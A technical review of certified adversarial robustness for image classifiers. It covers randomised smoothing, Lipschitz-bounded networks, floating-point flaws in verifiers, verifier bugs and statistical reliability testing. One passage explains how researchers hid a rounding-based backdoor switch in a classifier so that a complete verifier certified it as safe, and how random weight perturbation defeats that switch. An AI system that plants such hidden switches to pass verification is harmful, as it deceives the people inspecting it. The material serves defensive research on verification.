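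An adversarially trained network is a more sensible target for verification. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L keeps 58.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, so robustness proofs could in principle exist for up to 58.5% of the test images. Neither of the last two competition reports describes a proof for any ImageNet classifier at that ε.

The closest results in those reports are for TinyImageNet networks, which reach about 28% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255. An ImageNet classifier has 12 times as many input values and five times as many classes, and ε is four times as large. The larger ε alone makes the first layer's input ranges four times as wide, which loosens the bounds in every later layer. The TinyImageNet networks were also trained to keep their bounds tight, whereas adversarial training doesn't use a verifier's bounds.

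## What guarantees do randomised smoothing and Lipschitz bounds give?

ImageNet classifiers are hard to verify partly because verifiers have to bound millions of units, and the bounds get looser with every layer. Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this problem. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, which works with a network of any size. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Both methods give certificates for ImageNet images, mainly for ℓ2 balls.

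### Voting on noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any network f, which they call the base classifier, and build a new classifier g from it. For a picture x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose after random noise η is added:

g(x) = the class k with the highest P(f(x + η) = k)

The noise changes each pixel value by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If f chooses the most likely class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

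R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. Suppose that σ is 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01. The two probits are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is at least 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5 and 150,528 pixel values, the noise vector is typically about 194 long. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change much.

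To find out how much it can change, Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would lose the most votes. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the attacker's change. For this worst case, the probability of the top class falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ )

In the example, a change of length 1 could lower the top class's probability from 99% to 63% and, likewise, raise the runner-up's from 1% to 37%. The two probabilities are equal when r equals R, which gives the formula. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f, because any change longer than R would alter the answer for some base classifier with the same pA and pB.

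### The number of votes limits the radius

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 50%, use it for pA in the formula, with pB set to 1 − pA. Otherwise, give no certificate.

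The last step is safe but too conservative when there are 1,000 classes. If pA is 50% and pB is 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.32 with σ = 0.5, but this procedure gives none.

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that pA is 100%. If all n copies get the same label and the permitted chance of error is α, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The table gives this limit for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

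| Noisy copies | Lower bound on pA | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

Beyond 10,000 noisy copies of the image, ten times as much computation adds only about 0.3 to the radius. Raising σ proportionally increases the largest radius that can be certified, but the added noise makes the images harder to classify.

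Certifying one picture with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds on one graphics processor, using 100,000 noisy copies of the picture. At that speed, certifying the whole ImageNet validation set would take 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500 pictures. Classifying a picture without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds, using a vote of 100 copies.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the original network f may still have adversarial examples well inside the certified radius. An operator who certifies g but runs f on single images therefore has no guarantee. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, likewise describes the method as recasting the model as a smoothed classifier and certifying that classifier.

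Nobody can compute g exactly either, so the practical version takes a vote over finitely many noisy copies of the image and abstains when the vote is close. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays within R can still push the vote close to a tie, which makes the classifier abstain much more often.

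The certificate can also be wrong, and no number of noisy copies reduces the chance of error to zero. A 0.1% chance of error per picture means that at most 0.5 false certificates are expected among 500 pictures. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider even this rate unsuitable where security is critical, and object that lowering it takes many more copies. This drawback seems modest, however. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 1.91 to 1.82.

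### Results on ImageNet

Smoothing works with any base classifier in theory, but a network trained only on clean pictures usually classifies noisy ones badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their ResNet-50s on noisy pictures. At a radius of 0.5, their best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. To certify a radius of 3, they had to raise σ to 1, which lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%, and certified accuracy at that radius was 12%.

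Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids retraining the classifier. A separate network removes the noise from the image before an ordinary pre-trained classifier labels it. The certificate still holds because the two networks together count as the base classifier. The first version certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71.1% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, as the denoiser. Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but the team found that one large step gave higher accuracy, perhaps because each further step adds a little new noise and destroys information about the original picture. The classifier was a transformer with 88.6% ordinary accuracy, pre-trained on extra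 data, so the comparison with a ResNet-50 doesn't measure the effect of denoising alone.

The advantage disappeared at large radii, and at a radius of 3 the method certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Under heavy noise, a denoiser can return a clean-looking image that differs from the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) prepared the classifier for such mistakes by searching for noise that the denoiser handled especially badly and training it on the resulting images.

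In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) dropped the separate denoiser. They trained a single transformer, first to produce similar internal features for a picture at different noise levels, then to classify it. A smaller version certified 62.6% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and took 6 seconds to process 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. DensePure, a diffusion method that denoises each copy several times, certified 64.6% but took 52 minutes per picture.

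The table compares certified accuracy at four radii. Lei and colleagues do not report a figure for a radius of 3.

| Source | Base classifier | Pictures tested | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | diffusion model and transformer | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | transformer | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
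| Hedayatnia and colleagues | diffusion model and transformer | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 74% has a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points, so it isn't clearly better than the 71.1% from 2022. The improvement at a radius of 3 is too large to be due to chance. Lei and colleagues report beating the 2022 method at every radius, but their rerun of it used a less accurate classifier and gave 61.0% at a radius of 0.5. Progress since 2022 has therefore been mostly in speed and at large radii. All the later entries use transformers as classifiers, but a ConvNeXt could replace them without changing the method.

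*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method with a weaker guarantee. The method replaces the noisy passes with a formula for the approximate distribution of the logits, and draws its random samples from that distribution. The paper reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But the formula treats most of the network as linear around the picture, an approximation meant for small noise. The confidence bound covers only sampling error, so the certificate is valid only if the approximation doesn't overstate pA.

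### What an ℓ2 radius means for each pixel

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 sounds large beside the 4/255 (about 0.016) of the usual ℓ∞ tests, but the two limits measure different things. If n pixel values all change by the same amount, the length of the change is √n times that amount. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows these changes:

| Pixel values changed | Largest equal change, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
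| 1 | 127.5 |
| 100 | 12.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 |
| all 150,528 | 0.33 |

If every pixel value may change, the certificate covers changes of only a third of a grey level in each, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Covering an ℓ∞ ball of one grey level requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. The certified accuracies at radius 2 in the earlier table, which reach 40%, are therefore enough to cover this ball. Deterministic verification has reached about 28% certified accuracy at the same ε, but on the much smaller images of TinyImageNet.

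Covering every change of up to 4/255 per colour channel of each pixel requires an L2 radius of 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image got the same label, certifying that radius would require a noise level σ of at least 1.6. The ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy had already fallen to 44% at a σ of 1.

Several results from 2020 limit what a different kind of noise could achieve. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if noise guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier, its standard deviation must grow in proportion to ε√d for nearly all of the d pixel values. For ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, ε√d is about six times the whole range from black to white. The proof leaves out constant factors, but noise on that scale would hide the picture.

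*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) similarly showed that a method that uses only how often f is right under noise can't certify a useful ℓ∞ radius larger than a constant times 1/√d. Normally distributed noise achieves this radius, up to a constant factor. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also found such noise to be essentially the best choice.

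Higher resolution is less of an obstacle than these formulas suggest, because larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so σ can be four times as large while the picture stays equally visible. The certified ℓ2 radius then grows as fast as √d, and the guarantee per pixel stays the same. The results also don't apply to methods, such as verifiers, that use more information about the network than its votes.

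### Limiting how far each layer can stretch a change

A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If F computes the logits and both lengths are Euclidean, the classifier's answer stays the same within a radius of

margin / (L√2)

where the margin is the gap between the two highest logits. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the top logit falls while the runner-up rises by the same amount. With logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat", and L = 1, the certified radius is 2/√2, or 1.41. The certificate needs only one pass through the network, involves no random sampling, and applies to the network itself.

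Randomised smoothing follows the same principle. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding noise gives Φ⁻¹(p) for each class a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. The gap between two classes can therefore shrink by at most 2r/σ, which leads to the same formula for R.

A useful L is hard to find. Multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer gives a valid L for the whole network. Like interval bounds, this L is usually far too pessimistic for a deep network, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most.

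Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. ReLU already meets this requirement. For layers with weights, designers can add a training penalty for stretching, which enforces the limit only approximately. They can instead compute the weights from unrestricted parameters so that they always respect the limit, for example by dividing a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. They can also update the weights only in directions that preserve the limit. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every input unchanged, because layers that shrink their inputs also shrink the margin.

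Training also has to enlarge the margin, for example by subtracting a fixed amount from the correct class's logit before computing the penalty. Brau and colleagues compare two convolutional networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

### Has scaling closed the gap?

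The table gives the certified accuracy on ImageNet that Hu and colleagues report. LiResNet and BRONet are convolutional. The usual test radius for Lipschitz-bounded networks is 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Network | Parameters | Added generated pictures | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 40.7% | – |
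| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.2% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, scaling up raised the best result for Lipschitz networks by about eight percentage points. Smoothing had reached 37% certified accuracy with a ResNet-50 in 2019 and 54.3% with a diffusion model in 2022, so the gap between the two methods is smaller but still wide. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is half a point ahead of a BRONet that was trained with generated images and has less than a twentieth as many parameters. Generated images might also help LipNeXt on ImageNet, as they did on CIFAR-10.

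More parameters still help, but not by much. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points of certified accuracy at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling its depth raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. Ordinary accuracy is also low. The two-billion-parameter networks reach 57.0% when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% when trained for the larger.

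LipNeXt borrows from ConvNeXt's design but isn't a convolutional network. Assuming that the picture wraps around at its edges, Hu and colleagues proved that a filter sliding over a single grid preserves the length of every input only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the grid and perhaps flip its sign, so LipNeXt shifts some of its grids by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. This takes less computation than keeping full convolutions within the limit. Transformers face a bigger obstacle because standard attention, the step that lets patches depend on each other, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

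### Rotation, blur and patches

Smoothing can also certify robustness to changes that alter the pixels greatly. *TSS* (2020) describes how to randomise the amount of blur, brightness, contrast or translation instead of adding noise to each pixel. A vote over many randomly blurred copies then certifies robustness to a range of blur strengths. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports 59% certified accuracy for Gaussian blur with both its own method and TSS.

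Rotation is harder because the software has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones and round them. Turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same pixels as turning it by 15, but the basic proof only works if they match. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) deals with this by bounding the estimation error. *GSmooth* (2022), a more general method, had slightly lower certified accuracy than TSS on rotation, but was the only method compared that could certify any pictures against defocus or zoom blur.

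An adversarial patch is a small area that an attacker can fill with anything, such as a sticker on a road sign. *PatchCleanser* (2021) defends against patches by masking parts of the picture in turn, with the masks placed so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is. If the masked pictures get different labels, the defence adds a second mask and rejects any label that the second mask can change. A picture is certified if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 mask positions, certification takes 666 passes through the network, and the guarantee is deterministic. On ImageNet, a transformer with this defence had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

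However, the network has to recognise masked pictures. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the same defence certified only 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures with a normally trained ResNet-50, but 60.0% after the network was trained with masks.

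## Does a proof hold for the deployed system?

A verifier proves a statement about a formula in which every variable is a real number. The deployed classifier rounds the result of nearly every operation, so it can give a different answer from the formula on the same image. A bug in the verifier can also invalidate a proof, as can a later change to the weights or to the handling of images.

### How the program differs from the formula

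Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. This format can store 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. The order of the operations therefore matters:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Each value in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16 is a sum of 4,608 products. A graphics processor computes parts of such a sum in parallel, and the grouping depends on the chip, the software library and the algorithm the library selects. In the worst case, the rounding error in one of these sums is about 0.03% of the combined size of its terms. It is usually closer to 0.0004%, because most of the errors cancel. An error that small can change the answer only for images whose margin is almost zero, but an attacker can search for such images.

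### Networks with false proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such images using MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained two small convolutional networks, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, and took 32 test images for each that MIPVerify had proved robust. For each image, the search worked as follows:

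1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the ball with the lowest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches, and keep those that lower the margin in the real program.

The researchers repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in the machine-learning library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image in the ball that the program misclassified, although MIPVerify had reported a proof that there was none.

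Few ordinary photographs would have a margin this close to zero. Looser bounds also give some accidental protection. CROWN, which uses them, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones. One possible repair is to add a buffer, for example by proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary. Jia and Rinard object that no fixed buffer can guarantee that a proof holds, because a network's designer can make its rounding errors as large as they like. They built a network for which CROWN's proof was also false.

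A dishonest supplier could use these rounding differences to hide a backdoor. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a unit that computes 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 when fully active. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets 1, but a solver that first adds the 1 to 10¹⁷ gets 0, because even 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 decimal digits.

The team used this unit as a switch in a digit classifier. Slightly brightening the top-left pixel turned the switch on and changed every predicted digit to the next one. With MIPVerify, the computed worst-case error was 4.38%, the same as for the network without the switch. The true worst-case error was 100%, because the changes allowed to every test image included brightening that pixel enough to turn the switch on.

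Zombori and colleagues defended against the backdoor by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left accuracy unchanged but stopped the two huge weights from cancelling exactly. About half the time, the change disables the switch permanently, so an inspector can approve the altered network. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. The defence targets only this trick, and the team expects that others are possible.

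### Verifying the program that runs

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The exact result then lies between the limits, but the result the deployed program computes may not. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026), on research presented in 2025, illustrate this with the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2.

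| Order of addition | Result when run | Verifier's limits |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

If the verifier adds in the second order and the deployed program in the first, the program's result falls outside the limits the verifier computed. A network can use sums like these to detect the hardware's order of addition or precision. According to the slides, a forthcoming publication will present a verifier that handles differences in the order of addition.

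Safe rounding is also slow. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested several verifiers on nine problems from the VNN-COMP 2025 competition, with the usual preliminary attacks switched off. The verifier PyRAT rounds safely on a CPU, but it settled only one problem within the five-minute limit for each. On a GPU, it can't control the rounding, and it reported two false proofs.

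α,β-CROWN reported a false proof for one problem on a graphics processor and for two on an ordinary one. It had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition, where it used attacks and a mixed-integer solver. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, but nine problems are too few to rule out other bugs.

Another approach is to verify the network's actual code, using tools for ordinary software that model floating-point rounding exactly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of C code with known answers. One example is SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003.

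On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases, a wrong answer in 3%, and no answer in the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and the largest network in the test had 170,000 parameters, compared with VGG-16's 138 million. But Manino and colleagues report that most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark.

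### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs, and their bugs are hard to notice. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct, or every tool may have missed one. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by training networks to contain planted counterexamples. One part of the training loss made the network misclassify a chosen altered image by a very small margin. The other part was adversarial training, which removed the errors that attacks could easily find.

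The benchmark includes only planted counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found. It has 206 of them in 26 small networks, mixed with ordinary instances so that developers can't assume every instance has a counterexample.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs on networks with average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its mean. A software library that both tools use assumed that the distance between blocks always equals their width. When it did not, the computed limits were wrong. On two of these networks, α,β-CROWN "proved" all ten planted instances when it split on ReLUs. The developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases. The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, "proved" 19 of 20 planted instances on vision transformers, and the cause is still unknown.

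No tool reported a false proof on the ordinary convolutional ReLU networks in the benchmark. This is encouraging, but these networks classify images of only 5 × 5 pixels, and a bug might appear only with a larger network or a different kind of layer. VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that every instance in it has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug.

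Developers can also run sample images through the network and check that every unit's value is within the limits the verifier computed. A value outside the limits reveals a mistake even if the final answer is right. Ladner and colleagues describe ACT, a 2026 entrant that runs this check automatically.

### What a competition can and cannot settle

VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the tool that reports a counterexample has to produce it. If that tool can't, the organisers accept the other tool's proof.

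The vision transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition showed the weakness of this rule. No participant found a counterexample to any instance, and Marabou reported a proof for every one. Zhou and colleagues write that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The competition's rules provided no way to tell a better tool from a broken one. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, and a large lead on it is weak evidence of a better verifier unless someone can check the proofs.

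Even a counterexample can be hard to judge. Suppose the lowest margin in a ball is 0.00005. One tool correctly proves that the margin is always positive, and another submits the image with that margin as a counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance, so both answers could count as correct.

Under the stricter 2026 rules, the submitted image must satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the network's output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any proof of the same instance. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline image can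 depend on the software version and processor. Keeping both the same makes the verdict reproducible, but another computer might still give a different one.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is checkable only if the verifier records each step so that a much simpler program can confirm it.

In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), splitting on the first ReLU showed that y is at most 0 in one case and at most 0.5 in the other. To record this as a proof that y is always below 0.6, the verifier assumes that y ≥ 0.6 and derives a contradiction in each case (0.6 ≤ 0 and 0.6 ≤ 0.5).

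The record lists the cases and, for each one, the numbers by which to multiply the inequalities before adding them. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is a contradiction. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers, and most of the complicated code is for those two tasks.

The checker could have bugs too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a checker in a language that also supports mathematical proofs, and proved that the checker never accepts a false result. It uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors. It accepted all 456 Marabou proofs they tested it on.

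| Networks | ReLUs | Finding the proof | Checking with ordinary code | Checking with the proved checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 137 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Checking a proof with the proved checker took over four and a half times as long as finding it. The comparison leaves out proofs of 5 megabytes or more, and the team had to switch off some of the techniques that help Marabou handle larger networks. VGG-16 has about 100,000 times as many ReLUs as the larger network in the comparison.

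Proof size may be a worse obstacle than checking time. Every split adds a branch to the proof, and the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose merging similar units to get a smaller network whose range of outputs includes the original's. The proof would then have two parts, one about the smaller network and one showing that the merging was valid. The team had not yet measured how much this reduces proof size.

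Proof checking catches bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not rounding errors in the deployed classifier, because the proof is about the real-number formula. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the program can round away every numerical error. The order of addition then doesn't affect the result, and the verifier and the deployed program can agree exactly.

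### What else changes before deployment

Engineers often quantise a network before deployment, which means storing its weights and intermediate values as low-precision numbers, commonly 8-bit integers. Benoit Jacob and colleagues reported in 2018 that this lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 74.9%. A proof about the original weights does not apply to the rounded ones, so the verifier has to analyse the quantised network. Mirco Giacobbe and colleagues showed in 2020 that quantisation can make a network lose its robustness around an image, or gain robustness it lacked.

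The perturbation ball usually surrounds an image that software has already decoded and resized. Different JPEG decoders can round a pixel value differently, and a difference of one level equals the 1/255 radius of the ball used for the TinyImageNet networks. Resizing can have a much larger effect. In the DINOv3 tests, one ConvNeXt's accuracy on artistic renditions fell by nearly 12 points when it was given larger versions of the same pictures.

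A new compiler or library version can change how the same network computes its sums. In Jia and Rinard's CIFAR-10 tests, the search found false proofs for 25 of 32 images with the fast Winograd convolution algorithm, but for only 6 with another algorithm on the same graphics processor. A software update that switches algorithms can therefore change which images the classifier gets wrong without changing its weights.

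Memory faults can change the weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.01 turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues showed in 2019 that flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million reduced a quantised ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point, so accidental faults are much less dangerous than deliberate ones. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, and an operator can detect others by comparing the weights' checksum with a stored one.

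### Is it the right property?

Local robustness requires the network to give the same answer for every image in the ball, but that answer may no longer be right for some of them. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, checked counterexamples from α,β-CROWN by eye, with ε = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their counts imply that the network's new answer was reasonable in 79 of 695 cases (11%) for one handwritten-digit network and in 35 of 615 cases (6%) for a CIFAR-10 network. In one case, the altered image of a 0 also looked like a 6.

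A proof of robustness can guarantee wrong answers. If the ball around an image of a 0 contains an image that people would read as a 6, a network proven robust on that ball will classify the 6 as a 0. If the original image has the wrong label, the proof guarantees that wrong label throughout the ball.

Afzal and colleagues tried a more lenient property. Nine other classifiers labelled the original digit, and the property allowed the network to give any label that at least three of them had chosen. The share of unreasonable counterexamples fell to about 3% for the same network. But if three or more of the nine classifiers make the same mistake, the property allows that mistake.

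A larger problem is that few images in use lie inside any ball that a verifier has checked. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a value at a sharp edge from 0 to 255, while the usual ImageNet ball allows a change of only 4. Making a picture 10% brighter raises a pixel value of 200 to 220. Fog, an unfamiliar camera or an empty bird feeder changes the image far more, and classifiers often fail in these conditions.

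An operator could run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. A successful proof would show that no small change to that image alters the classifier's answer, but not that the answer is right, because a new image has no label to check it against. For example, the verifier could prove that a classifier keeps labeling a photo of an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird under every small change to the photo.

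## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

A safety claim is about the images a classifier will process in use, and proofs cover few of those. Testers can support such a claim directly by drawing test images from actual use and counting the mistakes. Claiming an error rate ten times lower requires ten times as many images.

### Failure per use

An operational profile gives the probability Op(x) that the next input will be x. The probability of failure per use is

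λ = Σ_x Op(x) · wrong(x)

where wrong(x) is 1 if the classifier errs on x and 0 if it doesn't. This is the population error from before, except that the classifier's users determine the distribution, not the people who collected the test set.

Suppose a roadside classifier misclassifies 0.1% of pictures taken in clear weather and 5% of those taken in fog. If 1% of its pictures are foggy, λ is 0.15%. On a coast where 20% are foggy, the same classifier has a λ of 1.1%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a reliability figure for ordinary software also holds only for a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for another.

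### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a tester draws n independent images from the operational profile and the classifier gets them all right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can claim a rate below p with 95% confidence once that chance is at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or approximately n ≥ ln(20)/p

Since ln(20) is about 3, the number of clean tests needed is about three divided by the claimed rate.

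| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A classifier that fails exactly once in 10,000 uses would still pass the 30,000-image test one time in 20.

The claim of 1 in 10,000 requires testing about 47,400 images if the classifier makes one mistake, and about 63,000 if it makes two. The tester should choose the number of permitted mistakes in advance. Suppose a tester plans for 30,000 images but extends the test to 47,400 after a single mistake. A classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Retraining the classifier to correct the mistake produces a different classifier, so the count of tested images starts again from zero.

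Images from the same scene are not independent tests. If a scene supplies m images and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n images are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 30,000 video frames from 1,000 scenes, 30 from each. With ρ = 0.5 they count as about 1,900 tests and support a claim of only 1 in 650. If the classifier always gets either all or none of a scene's frames right, they count as 1,000 tests.

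If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier appears to fail on about 300 of 30,000 images, and someone has to review each apparent failure. The rate of wrong labels in ImageNet is about ten times higher. A wrong answer that matches a wrong label is more dangerous, because no one reviews it. If this hides a share h of the failures, the tester needs ln(20) / (p(1 − h)) images. With h at 20%, that is about 37,400 instead of 30,000, but the tester would have to know h to make this correction.

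### Why testing can't show ultra-high reliability

Regulators often require that a critical system in a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. The expected time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, which is more than a million years with one test unit or 114 years with 10,000. A good estimate would also require more than one observed failure.

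Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Some image classifiers fit this description. A processor that classifies 1,000 images a second would classify 3 billion in 35 days. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also decide whether each answer is right. At ten seconds per image, labelling 3 billion images would take one person more than 4,000 working years, and finding that many independent images might be even harder.

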